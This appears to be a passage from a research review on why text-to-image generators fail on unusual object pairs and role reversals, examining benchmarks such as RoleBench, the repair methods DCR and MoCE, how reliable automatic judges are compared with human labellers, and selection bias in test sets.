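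### A mouse chasing a cat

Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reversed triads. Their test, RoleBench, covers ten actions: chasing, riding, throwing, holding, following, feeding, pulling, lifting, carrying and kissing. Each has a usual version, such as a cat chasing a mouse, and its reverse. The researchers wanted the participants and the action to be common, so that only the direction was unusual.

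Each generator produced 40 pictures of every version, half from a plain prompt and half from detailed descriptions. An automatic scorer, VQAScore, rated from 0 to 100 how well each picture matched its own prompt and the opposite one. The bias is the second score minus the first, so a positive value means the picture fits the wrong direction better.

| Generator | Bias, usual version | Bias, reversed version |
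|---|---|---|
| SDXL | −26.3 | 23.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | −29.3 | 17.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −33.6 | 20.9 |
| AuraFlow2 | −23.6 | 10.1 |
| DALL-E 3 | −27.7 | 16.0 |

All five generators tended to draw the usual version when the prompt described the reverse. The researchers argue that rarity alone doesn't explain this, mainly because generators failed at "mouse chasing cat" but succeeded at "mouse chasing boy", which they consider similarly rare. They conclude that the many pictures of cats chasing mice cause the failure, since pictures of boys chasing mice are much less common. The example also counts against the role explanation, because the mouse is an unlikely chaser in both prompts.

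The argument depends on frequencies that nobody counted. A mouse chasing a boy may well be as rare as a mouse chasing a cat, but the ten main pairs are less convincing. RoleBench treats a fireman carrying a scientist as frequent, though it is probably almost as rare as a scientist carrying a fireman. It treats a dog pulling a man as rare, though this is a common sight. The other substitute prompts are inconclusive because the researchers told GPT-4o to choose ones that are easy for image models and to prefer common interactions. A dog pulling a sled, for instance, isn't a rare combination.

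A side experiment gives a better hint. To test a repair method, Malakouti and Kovashka measured the bias of unmodified SDXL on four small groups of prompts.

| Prompts | Bias |
|---|---|
| Baby feeding woman, baby kissing mother | 38.3 |
| Mouse chasing cat, horse riding astronaut, monkey lifting zoo trainer | 19.5 |
| Mouse following cat, scientist carrying fireman | 9.5 |
| Zebra chasing tiger, mouse riding cat, ballerina lifting coach | 2.6 |

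The bias is largest where the reverse is an everyday scene and smallest in a group where it mostly isn't, as the competing-association explanation predicts. (The tiger chasing a zebra is an exception.) With two or three prompts per group, this is only suggestive. A bias near zero means only that the pictures matched both directions about equally well, not that they were right.

To reduce the bias, the researchers trained SDXL further on pictures of related scenes, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a dog chasing a cat. The retrained model's bias fell from 23.1 to 7.9, but almost entirely because its pictures matched the usual version less well (79.7 before, 65.8 after). The score for the requested version barely rose, from 56.6 to 57.9. Human raters preferred the retrained model's pictures to those of plain SDXL in 69% of comparisons. But if the automatic scores are right, weakening the tendency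 toward the usual version was not enough to produce the requested scene, which suggests that the combination was also unfamiliar.

Reversing a triad also changes which participant comes first in the prompt. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) documents pictures in which the order of mention swapped who did what, even for ordinary prompts such as one about a standing director and a sitting model. Comparing "a mouse chasing a cat" with "a cat chased by a mouse" would show how much of the bias comes from word order.

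### Pushing the competing scene away

Kang and Zwicker intervened on the competing scene directly. A language model named the common version of each rare prompt, and their method, DCR, steered the video generator Mochi away from it. Mochi normally compares its prediction for the prompt, p_request, with its prediction for a blank prompt, p_blank, and exaggerates the difference. DCR adds a third prediction, p_common, for the common version:

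u = w · (p_request − p_blank)

a = w′ · (p_common − p_blank) − u

u* = u − λ · a

The first line is the usual update, with strength w. The second is the shift from that update toward the common scene, with a smaller strength w′. The third removes some of u's component along a. The factor λ controls how much is removed, and is zero if u and a point in opposing directions. The correction is applied between 20% and 80% of the way through generation and grows over that period, because corrections in the earliest steps disrupted the layout.

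The share of videos that GPT-4o judged to show the common version fell from 47% to 31%. A standard negative prompt, which gives Mochi the common version as something to avoid, lowered the share only to 44% and often produced nearly black frames. Changing how strongly the common scene influences the result therefore changes how often the request fails, which is better evidence for competing associations than a correlation. But Kang and Zwicker did not try steering away from an unrelated scene, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right scene to steer away from.

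The judge's collapse verdicts also conflict with its scores. The largest improvement was for prompts about materials in unusual states, such as a melting ice sculpture in a snowy field, where the share of videos judged to have collapsed into the common version fell from 72% to 18%. The judge's instructions allow a fully collapsed video at most 2 points out of 5. If 72% of Mochi's videos had fully collapsed, their average score could not exceed 2.84, even if all the others were perfect. The reported average is 3.38, so the judge must have given more than 2 points to some videos it counted as collapsed.

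The remaining failures suggest that competition is only part of the explanation, because Mochi often produced a different wrong scene when DCR steered it away from its usual one. The researchers generated new videos for the 124 prompts that had failed with DCR, and 72 failed again. In 42 of those, the video showed something other than the common version that the language model had named. The researchers compared 29 of the 42 with Mochi's ordinary output for the same prompt, and none matched.

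These results are all for video generators. HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, the other two in the study, also produced many common versions (38% and 52%), but Kang and Zwicker tested the repair only on Mochi and left image generators to future work.

### Whether newer generators behave the same way

According to a later note on Lovering and Pavlick's project page, reinforcement learning, which trains a generator on feedback about its pictures, has apparently helped with such failures. Lovering still expects milder versions of the same problems to persist. Nobody seems to have repeated the triad counts with a generator from 2025 or 2026, and doing so for the leading commercial ones would be impossible without their training data.

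The evidence is therefore indirect. Lei and colleagues found a gap between familiar and rare pairs, but they didn't count how often the pairs appeared in any training data, so the gap doesn't show that rarity was the cause. In their main benchmark, they compared ordinary scenes with scenes under altered laws of nature, where the prompt stated what the picture should show. One of the two judge models gave Nano Banana Pro 0.95 on the ordinary scenes and 0.67 on the altered ones, and gave FLUX.2-dev 0.81 and 0.42.

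Lei and colleagues suggest that stronger knowledge of ordinary scenes can make altered ones harder to generate. Their example is Qwen-Image, which is good at ordinary scenes but mediocre at altered ones. However, the scores in their table are mostly evidence against this. Across the ten open generators, the ordinary and altered scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so a generator that is better at one kind of scene is usually better at the other. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring rules, which give a generator zero for an altered scene if it fails the ordinary one.

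The results of Hu and colleagues also suggest that habit is not the main obstacle for the best generators. The table gives the percentage of pictures that met every hard requirement. The world-knowledge prompts require the generator to follow facts, such as those about flags and time differences.

| Generator | Contrary to common sense | World knowledge | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 27.8 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
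| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 24.1 | 2.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 23.0 | 6.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The three strongest generators score well above their average in the first column, which should be among the worst if generators regularly replaced odd scenes with familiar ones. This doesn't show that odd scenes are easy, however, because the categories differ in many other ways and the researchers chose hard prompts for all of them.

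Image generators can draw at least some role reversals. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026), which tests how well models understand counter-intuitive pictures, used Google's Gemini image model to draw them. GPT-4o-mini first turned each reversal into a detailed description of what a viewer would see. This may remove much of the difficulty, since the generator no longer has to work out what a short, strange sentence should look like.

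### Control prompts for a failed pair

An evaluator who finds a failing pair can also test related prompts, because the three explanations predict different results for them. In the table below, the tea cup is the unfamiliar member of the pair.

| Prompt | Unfamiliar combination | Competing association | Unfamiliar member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tea cup | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| A glass of iced coke | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
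| A tea cup of gravel | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Iced coke in a flower vase | Fails in various ways | Fails, showing a glass | Succeeds |
| A tea cup of cold, fizzy brown liquid with ice | Fails | Improves | Fails |

The gravel prompt serves the same purpose as the mouse chasing a boy. It keeps the tea cup and the rarity but removes the rival, because gravel has no usual container. It is a fair control only if gravel in a tea cup is as rare as coke in one, and that count is missing from RoleBench. One such prompt is also not enough, because gravel may be easier to draw than coke for unrelated reasons. It would be much better to compare five or ten fillings that have no usual container with as many that have one.

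The last prompt replaces the word "coke" with a description, as Lei and colleagues did with names in their test. An improvement would be only weak evidence of a competing association, because the longer wording also describes the contents of the cup in more detail.

Some pairs of objects are probably rare but sensible. *Stranger Things* (2026), which studies objects that appear without their usual neighbours, sorts scenes by a normalised form of PMI and notes that this measures co-occurrence, not whether a scene makes sense. Coke in a tea cup is rare and slightly odd, while a stapler beside a pineapple is probably just as rare but easy to imagine. If generators draw sensible rare pairs well and odd rare pairs badly, rarity is not what makes the odd ones fail.

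With enough pairs, an evaluator could fit Lovering and Pavlick's regression to nouns. The evaluator would replace the frequency of the requested triad with the number of times coke and tea cup occur together. The frequency of the reversed triad would become the number of times coke and glass occur together, counted in the training pictures rather than the captions. Separate counts for coke and for tea cups would account for cases where either one is unfamiliar on its own.

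## Deciding whether an image is correct

Control prompts are useful only if someone can tell which pictures are correct. If a prompt asks for Coke in a tea cup, a tall glass is clearly wrong, but a squat glass with a handle is harder to judge, and so is an opaque cup of something dark that might be coffee. People disagree about such pictures. Many automatic judges were trained on the same kind of captioned web pictures as the generators, so they may do poorly on the same combinations.

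### Human raters and their rules

Zhao and colleagues had five people examine the pictures. The majority decided when the raters differed slightly, and a senior expert looked again when they differed more. The paper does not explain what counts as a slight difference or report how often the raters disagreed. Each pair's level was then determined by how many of its 20 pictures were correct.

| Correct pictures out of 20 | Level |
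|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 1 |
| 11 to 15 | 2 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 |
| None | 5 |

Accepting a single wrong picture is enough to move a pair from level 5 to level 4. If raters accept 2% of wrong pictures at random, a pair that the generator never draws correctly has a 0.98^20 chance of staying at level 5, or about 67%. If they accept 5%, the chance falls to 36%. Overly strict raters put pairs at level 5 that don't belong there.

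The raters' rules could lead them to reject correct images or accept incorrect ones. They recognised Shanghai by landmarks such as the Oriental Pearl TV Tower, and hot tea by the transparency of the liquid. Under these rules, a good picture of an ordinary Shanghai side street fails, and so does hot tea with milk, while a clear cold tea might pass. Zhao and colleagues justify the rules by "verified model tendencies", which seems to mean the way generators usually draw these things. The rules probably make the verdicts more consistent. But the test is meant to show whether a generator can depart from its usual output, and raters who look for that output will sometimes penalise the generator for doing so.

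Even simple rules need to be written down. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version retrained by reinforcement learning. Three people labelled the pictures, and one of them accepted some cut watermelons as pink and rejected others. After the three agreed on rules for disputed colours and counts, the number of prompts that only the original model could draw rose from three to five, while the number that only the retrained model could draw stayed at 20. Two of the labellers agreed on 98 of a more typical set of 100 pictures, so people can be very consistent when the prompts are short and concrete.

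### Scores that match a picture to its text

CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's encodings of a picture and a text. ImageReward is a model trained on about 137,000 expert rankings of generated pictures, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The experts considered each picture's match to its prompt, its quality and its harmlessness. Both methods return a number, so an evaluator still has to choose a cut-off for "correct".

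Zhao and colleagues used both scores to compare correct pictures of iced coke in a tea cup, made with their own repair method, with pictures from Stable Diffusion XL that showed the coke in a glass. The correct pictures got much lower scores on both. However, the researchers scored each picture against the words "iced coke" alone, so showing the tea cup could not raise either score.

The researchers blame the material of the cup, which could matter in two ways. If CLIP's training images mostly showed iced coke in glasses, a glass would make a picture match "iced coke" more closely. An opaque cup also hides most of the drink, leaving less coke to recognise. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the researchers hand-picked the glasses for their resemblance to tea cups. The comparison does show that scoring a picture on one member of a pair can penalise a correct picture, but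 scoring it on the whole prompt might not.

Zhao and colleagues also subtracted a picture's score for one member of the pair from its score for the other, reasoning that a large difference means one of them is missing. With CLIPScore, Stable Diffusion XL had an average difference of 1.09 on the level 5 pairs, which had failed every time, and 0.91 on all the others, which had sometimes succeeded (on a scale they enlarged tenfold). That gap is small. A picture that contains neither thing could also have a difference near zero.

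### How CLIP copes with rare pairs

Qu and Xie tested CLIP on far more pairs. Each of their 200,000 pairs combines an ImageNet category, such as a music speaker, with another drawable thing, and the pairs cover a wide range of PMI in LAION-400M. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote a one-sentence caption for each pair, and FLUX.1-dev drew a picture from it. A version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M was then used to identify the ImageNet object by comparing the picture with a short phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a music speaker", and choosing the closest match.

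CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. Qu and Xie also report this as a 30% relative drop, which implies a fall from roughly 47% to 33%. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly labelled a music speaker with a cable wrapped around it, but labelled a speaker with butter melting over it as a joystick.

The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. CLIP is either right or wrong about each picture, so a correlation this high must describe averages over groups of pictures with similar PMI, and it doesn't mean that PMI predicts the result for any one picture. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest version of CLIP and 13.4 for the largest, so using a larger version hardly helped.

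FLUX.1-dev may have drawn the rare pairs badly, in which case CLIP was right not to recognise the objects. Qu and Xie report that the generator produced realistic pictures even for low-PMI pairs, and they print some examples, but they don't say how many of the 200,000 pictures were correct. In tests by Baek and colleagues, FLUX.1-Dev scored only 0.81 on prompts with two named objects, so missing objects could explain much of a 14-point gap if most of them were in the rare pairs. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a benchmark made of counterintuitive generated pictures, reports that the most common fault was a picture that only partly matched its caption, and five experts had to check the pictures. Qu and Xie list the generator's possible trouble with uncommon prompts as a limitation.

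Their next experiment answers most of this objection. They pasted a small picture of another object, at most 10% of the size of the photograph, onto a random spot in real ImageNet photographs, so the main object was certainly present. FLUX.1-dev drew each pasted object alone on a white background, so it never had to combine objects. CLIP's accuracy was still 10 points lower for the rarest 5% of pairs than for the most common 5%, although the correlation was weaker (0.75). The pasted objects look out of place, but they do in common pairs too. The edited photographs therefore show more convincingly than the generated pictures that CLIP itself has trouble with rare pairs.

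Qu and Xie reduced this weakness with further training on edited photographs, but only for that kind of picture. The gap on new edited photographs shrank from 10 points to 1, while results on the generated pictures were almost the same as after training on unedited photographs. An evaluator who improves a judge with one set of unusual pictures therefore can't assume that it will handle another set.

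### From CLIP to a model that answers questions

The effect also appeared in LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP to process a picture and a language model to answer questions about it. Qu and Xie tested it on two standard collections of questions about ordinary photographs, and averaged the PMI of the words in each question and its correct answer. On open-ended questions, LLaVA was 15 points less accurate for the 5% with the lowest average PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was 4 points on yes-or-no questions. These gaps are weaker evidence than the results with pasted objects, because questions with unusual combinations of words may also be harder for other reasons.

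Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", LLaVA was also more likely to say "yes" when the words in the question had a higher PMI, meaning that they occur together more often than chance would predict (r = 0.77). Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" regardless of what the picture shows. But LLaVA may instead be better at recognising familiar combinations, which would produce the same correlation on these questions. To demonstrate a bias, they would need to show that LLaVA also says "yes" more often to familiar combinations than to unfamiliar ones when the combination is absent from the picture.

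A judge with these weaknesses can misread a correct picture of coke in a tea cup in two ways. It may fail to recognise the cup, as CLIP failed to recognise the buttered speaker, or it may report a glass because it associates coke with glasses. The experiments show the first error directly, but the second is inferred, mostly from the "yes" answers. Either error would count a correct picture as the generator's failure. This would be hard to notice if most of the pictures were wrong, because a judge that tends to answer "no" to "Is the coke in a tea cup?" is right every time the generator draws a glass.

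A judge that makes more mistakes on rare pairs than on familiar ones can distort any comparison between them. Lei and colleagues found that ten open generators scored 0.07 to 0.15 lower on rare pairs. A judge as uneven as CLIP could produce a gap that large even if every image were correct. Current judges are probably less uneven than the CLIP models Qu and Xie tested, but the true size of the gap remains uncertain until someone measures the judge's mistakes on both groups.

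There is some evidence that vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, can report what a picture shows even when it is not what they would expect. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) tested several on pictures of objects in the wrong colour. When asked for the colour of "this" object, they were right more than 80% of the time, and their errors mostly confused similar hues, such as gold and orange. When asked what colour such objects usually are, they often gave the colour in the picture instead of the usual one. This is the opposite of the feared error, in which a model's expectations override the picture. But colour is easy to read off a picture, and the test did not involve unusual pairs of objects.

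### How newer judges compare with people

Most evaluators now use a vision-language model to judge each image by asking it specific questions. On ordinary prompts, the best of these models agree well with people. Ban and colleagues took 100 prompts written by real users, generated an image for each with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and had one person answer 1,810 yes-or-no questions about the images. Gemini 3 Flash matched that person's answers 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%.

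A weaker model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was only about five points less accurate, but nearly all its mistakes were wrong "yes" answers. It said "yes" to 99% of the questions where the person had said "yes", but said "no" to only 49% of the others, so it missed about half of the faults. Overall accuracy hides this because about 70% of the correct answers were "yes". The wrong "yes" answers were mostly about fine details, such as which of the god Vishnu's eight hands holds the conch.

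Bhatnagar's results show that a judge's error rates also depend on where the pictures come from. For each of 398 prompts, people labelled one picture from the retrained model and the best of 16 from the original model, as chosen by a vision-language model. Bhatnagar compared these labels with the verdicts of two automatic judges, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and an object detector combined with a colour classifier.

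| Judge | Source of the pictures | Correct pictures accepted (%) | Wrong pictures accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Best of 16 | 95.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Retrained model | 95.0 | 18.8 |
| Detector | Best of 16 | 78.9 | 13.6 |
| Detector | Retrained model | 89.7 | 9.4 |

Qwen3-VL-8B accepted over a third of the wrong pictures in the first row. The model that chose these pictures had already discarded those with mistakes it could detect, so the remaining mistakes were ones that vision-language models tend to miss. Two other judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, similarly accepted the wrong choices. A vision-language judge will probably overrate an image product that uses a similar model to choose among its drafts.

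The detector was also uneven, but in a different way. It accepted a smaller share of the original model's correct pictures than of the retrained model's, with a gap of about 21 points on prompts that mention colours and about 5 on other prompts. The retraining had rewarded pictures that satisfied a similar detector with the same colour classifier, but replacing the classifier did not make the judge even. These errors were large enough to change the conclusion of the comparison. The retrained model led by 5.5 points when people judged the pictures and by 10.8 when the detector did, but the original model led by 0.5 when Qwen3-VL-8B did.

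Neither study chose its prompts for rarity. Bhatnagar's prompts follow the GenEval templates. Some are odd, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza, but the results don't separate them from the rest.

*Blending Concepts* comes closer to the problem of unusual pairs, because its visual metaphors combine distant ideas, such as a cigarette and the shadow of a gun. Five people answered multiple-choice questions about 200 pictures, half from FLUX.2-dev and half from Qwen-Image, and the paper compares their answers with those of two judges. The figures are balanced accuracy, which weights each possible answer equally so that a judge can't score well just by favouring the most common one.

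| What the question asks | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the two ideas is recognisable | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| What the picture means | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Which parts of the two ideas correspond | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| How the two ideas are combined | 71.3 | 73.9 |

The judges were fairly good at recognising the two ideas but much worse at telling how they were combined. For coke in a tea cup, this suggests that a judge will find it easier to check for a cup and a cold brown drink than to check that the drink is in the cup. The low figures may also affect the benchmark's finding that generators appeared to do worst on metaphors in which one idea replaces the other. Only 18.9% of these were judged to have the right structure, but the judge was least reliable on questions about structure.

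The drop from Qwen3.5-27B's 91.9% on ordinary prompts to its average of 80.2% on metaphors can't be attributed to unusual content, because the two studies used different questions and different measures of accuracy. The metaphors also came from pictures on Pinterest, and nobody counted how rare the combinations are. No study described here tests a 2026 judge on pairs of known rarity, as Qu and Xie did with CLIP and LLaVA.

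Using several automatic judges does not replace human labels, because the judges may share the same blind spots. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 ranked the 11 generators in *Blending Concepts* almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.991 for the multiple-choice questions, but that does not rule out shared errors. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), automatic judges and people compared pairs of pictures by how strongly they expressed a value. The judges agreed with one another 74% of the time, while people agreed with one another only 54% of the time. Yet the best judge agreed only weakly with the human majority. People considered the two pictures about equal in 30 of 60 cases, and the judges did so in 5. This task did not test prompt fidelity, and automatic scoring agreed with people much better when the question was only whether a value was present.

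### Checking the judge

An evaluator can find out how far to trust a judge by having people label a sample of the same pictures. For a test of unusual pairs, the sample has to include both rare and familiar pairs.

1. Write the rules first. They should say, for example, whether a glass cup with a handle counts as a tea cup. If the labellers disagree about a case, add a rule and apply it to every picture.
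2. Divide the pairs into groups by rarity, using counts where possible, and draw pictures at random from each group. Sample each generator separately, because the judge's errors may differ between them.
3. Have two people label each picture without seeing the judge's verdict or the generator's name. It helps to ask what the drink is in before showing them the prompt, so that the prompt doesn't suggest the answer. Their replies will also reveal which object replaced the cup.
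4. Put the same questions to the judge in a sensible order. Ban and colleagues ask whether an object is present before asking about its properties, and count the later questions as failed if it is missing. Otherwise a judge might credit the tea cup with the handle of a glass mug.
5. For each group, report the share of correct pictures that the judge rejects and the share of wrong pictures that it accepts.

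The sample needs enough wrong pictures, which can be hard to get from a good generator. If 200 labelled pictures include only 20 wrong ones and the judge accepts 4 of them, the true share of wrong pictures it accepts could plausibly be from about 8% to 42%. The type of prompt matters too. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that researchers accepted about 90% of generated pictures meant to contradict expectations about shape but only 36.4% of those about counting, though some of the rejected pictures were ambiguous or of poor quality. A sample made up mostly of shape prompts would therefore provide little evidence of how a judge treats wrong pictures.

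With both error rates, the evaluator can also correct the failure rate. If f is the true share of wrong pictures, a the share of wrong pictures that the judge accepts, and b the share of correct pictures that it rejects, the judge will report

reported rate = f · (1 − a) + (1 − f) · b

and therefore

f = (reported rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

If 40% of a generator's pictures were wrong, the measured failure rate would be 29% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 47% with the detector, assuming both had the same error rates as on Bhatnagar's best-of-16 pictures.

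The correction has to use the judge's separate error rates for rare and familiar pairs. Suppose a generator gets 20% of each group wrong, and the judge accepts 20% of the wrong pictures in each. If the judge also rejects 5% of the correct familiar pictures and 15% of the correct rare ones, the measured failure rates will be 20% for familiar pairs and 28% for rare ones. Correcting both with the judge's average error rates would give about 14% and 26%, which widens the false gap.

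## What a failure rate from a generated test set measures

Even when every picture is judged correctly, a failure rate describes only the pairs in the test set. Someone who tries 10,000 pairs and keeps only the 100 that a generator failed to draw gets a 100% failure rate, and so does someone who tries 150 and keeps the 100 that failed. The rate does not measure how often the generator fails in ordinary use, where few people ask for things like coke in a tea cup.

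### Twenty failures in a row

Zhao and colleagues gave their worst rating, level 5, to pairs with no correct picture among 20. That doesn't mean the generator is unable to draw them. If each picture has a 5% chance of being correct, and the pictures are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so 36% of such pairs would get the worst rating. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with 20 failures, we can solve (1 − p)^20 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 14%. A generator that draws a pair correctly one time in seven could plausibly score zero.

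The 20 pictures were also not fully independent, because they came from five prompts with four pictures each. If all four pictures from each prompt came out alike, there would be only five independent tries, and the limit would rise from 14% to 45%.

When an evaluator tests many pairs, some produce no correct pictures through bad luck. A rule that keeps only pairs with no correct pictures keeps all of these, and some will succeed if the same generator draws them again. Among pairs with a true success rate of 5%, 64% would produce at least one correct picture in a second batch of 20. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing pairs with one batch of pictures and measuring the failure rate with another.

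### A repair method and a baseline of zero

This matters for MoCE (Mixture of Concept Experts), the method Zhao and colleagues propose for fixing such failures in Stable Diffusion XL.

1. GPT-3.5 decides which of the two things to draw first, in this case the tea cup.
2. The generator starts with "a tea cup" as its whole prompt, and the program saves the unfinished picture at each step.
3. The generator continues from one of the saved pictures with the full prompt.
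4. The program works out the difference between the result's CLIPScores for the two things.
5. If the difference is 0.6 or more, the program chooses an earlier or later saved picture and repeats the second stage, up to three times.

Zhao and colleagues tested MoCE on the 173 level 5 pairs that involve a latent concept, again with 20 pictures per pair. More than half of the pairs now had at least one correct picture, and several reached level 1, which requires at least 16 correct ones.

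The baseline, plain Stable Diffusion XL, scores zero on all 173 pairs because pairs were selected for that result, so no baseline could have scored higher. If plain Stable Diffusion XL had a 3.5% chance of drawing each picture correctly, a fresh batch would move about half of the pairs off level 5 without any repair. The appendix suggests that the original pictures came from Midjourney, in which case the zero was not measured on the generator that MoCE modifies.

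MoCE also gets more attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and successes could be recognised perfectly, three attempts would raise the chance of a correct final picture to 14%. CLIPScore is far from perfect, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

The comparison still provides some evidence, because the researchers also generated new images with DALL-E 3, Attend-and-Excite and Anole, an open model that generates text and images together. DALL-E 3 improved about as much as MoCE, which did better than DALL-E 3 on three of the four patterns and worse on the fourth. Attend-and-Excite and Anole improved little. If MoCE's gain came only from bad luck in the first batch, those two should have gained as well, provided they draw such pairs about as well as plain Stable Diffusion XL. MoCE therefore probably helps, but by how much is unknown.

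MoCE roughly halved the average CLIPScore difference between the two things, both on the level 5 pairs and on the others. These automatic scores don't settle the question, because MoCE searches for pictures in which that difference is small and would tend to reduce it whether or not people considered the pictures correct.

A fair comparison would use fresh pictures from every system, including plain Stable Diffusion XL, and allow each the same number of attempts. It should also include pairs that the plain generator sometimes draws correctly, in case the repair makes those worse.

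### The generator that chose the pairs

Generating new pictures removes the effect of bad luck, but the set still isn't neutral between generators, because the selected pairs are likely to be hard for the generator used to select them and may be easier for another.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) reports a similar effect in language model benchmarks whose makers drop questions that too many models on a panel answer correctly. A model's vote affects whether a question is dropped only when one more correct answer would exceed the limit. The question is then dropped if the model solves it and kept if it fails, so voting can never raise the model's own score on the questions that remain. With random panels of eight models, voting lowered a model's score by an average of 4.07 points on a programming benchmark and 6.48 on a general knowledge benchmark. With 96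 models on the panel, the loss on the programming benchmark was only 0.39 points.

Fresh outputs reduced this penalty but did not remove it. When Li selected programming tasks using the models' answers to one prompt format and scored them on another, the models lost 1.24 points instead of 4.05. A level 5 set chosen with Midjourney's pictures is selected using only one generator, so Midjourney should not be ranked against other generators on that set.

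A filtered set can also be much easier for a model that took no part in the filtering. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. To find questions whose options hinted at the answer, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options. Removing the questions it could often answer this way left 8,128, and Haiku got 20.4% of those right, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, also shown only the options, got 51.5% right.

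A high failure rate on pairs selected with one generator may not apply to another. An evaluator should name the generator used for selection and report its results, and those of closely related versions, separately from the rest. Using several unrelated generators to select the pairs would also help.

### The same pair in different words

All 499 pairs in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment failed when the prompt only named the two things, as in "iced coke, tea cup". When the prompts were full sentences, 227 of the pairs (45%) succeeded at least once. Testing only the bare prompts would have given a failure rate of 100%.

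Wording may not explain all of the difference. Each pair got 20 chances with the sentences, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many pictures they made from each bare prompt. The bare prompt also doesn't ask for the coke to be in the cup, so a picture can match that prompt without matching the sentence.

*MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording by comparing pictures from logically equivalent prompts, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat". In 59% of cases for Flux.dev and 71% for DALL-E 3, the pictures differed in which objects were present, how many there were or where they were placed. However, some of the prompts are very awkward because the researchers built them from rules of logic.

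These figures don't isolate the effect of wording, because two pictures from the same prompt can also differ. Suppose each picture is correct 64% of the time, regardless of wording, and a wrong picture never matches the other one. The two pictures would then disagree 59% of the time (1 − 0.64²). A control that generates two pictures from the same prompt would show how much disagreement to expect without any change in wording.

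Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, separate a change in wording from a change in meaning. They start with a sentence such as "a cat chasing a mouse", and compare it with a reversal ("a mouse chasing a cat") and a rewording ("a mouse being chased by a cat"). A judge scores how well each picture matches each sentence. For sentences a and b, with pictures I_a and I_b, the change is

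γ = |S(a, I_b) − S(a, I_a)| + |S(b, I_b) − S(b, I_a)|

where S is the match between a sentence and a picture, from 0 to 1. A good generator should have a large γ for the reversal and a γ near zero for the rewording. In the researchers' example, these are 0.13 and 0.04, a difference of only 0.09. The generator drew almost the same scene for all three sentences, yet the average match was 0.85, which looks like a good result. Even the best of the 13 generators they tested reached an average difference of only about 0.2.

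For noun pairs, *The Wording Effect* (2026), a study of language models, proposes a simpler remedy, which is to test several versions of each question that have the same correct answer and report the original score inside an interval. The upper end is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one version, and the lower end is the share it gets right in every version. If we treat the bare prompt as the original, the success rate in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was 0%, with an upper end of 45%. Adding versions can widen the interval but never narrow it, so an evaluator should fix the number of versions in advance and generate the same number of images for each.

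### Requests with no clear picture

In Zhao and colleagues' study, all 15 pairs that blended a sport with a wrong drink container failed. But a correct picture of tennis and a wine glass might show a tiny match inside the glass, a player holding the glass, or a glass standing on the court. If the prompt doesn't say which, the judge has to choose an interpretation, and the image may fit a different one.

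Removing this pattern would lower the overall yield of the twelve blends only from 74% to 72%. The pattern would matter more if an evaluator told a language model to produce more of whatever fails most, because that would reward the model for writing unclear requests.

Prompts that no picture can satisfy account for a larger share of failures as generators improve. Suppose 10% of the prompts are impossible in this way, and a generator fails on 30% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 37%, and about a quarter of the failures come from the impossible prompts. If a better generator fails on only 5% of the rest, the overall rate is 14.5%, but more than two-thirds of the failures come from the impossible prompts, so the rate mainly reflects defects in the test set.

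Zhu and colleagues set 14 criteria for valid prompts, including "visualizability", which means that a person can imagine the scene. A cat flying a butterfly-shaped kite is absurd but easy to imagine, so it meets this criterion. Language models first checked every sample and removed those that clearly failed a criterion. Two of 15 annotators then reviewed each remaining sample, and one of three experts settled any disagreement. This left 11,454 samples, each with three sentences.

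For noun pairs, two people could describe or sketch the correct picture before anyone sees the generator's output. If their answers differ in ways that would change whether an image passes, the prompt needs rewriting. A correct picture from any source, including another generator, also shows that the prompt can be satisfied.

### Many prompts and few ideas

A test set of five hundred pairs can still be narrow if a language model produced them from a handful of ideas. Zhao and colleagues looked for new patterns because GPT-3.5 had begun to return duplicates. When Zhu and colleagues used the same model to write test sentences, it tended to produce patterns common in its training data rather than rarer combinations, even when a template specified the rarer ones. They therefore had GPT-3.5 write only the first sentence of each sample and used fixed rules to swap words in it.

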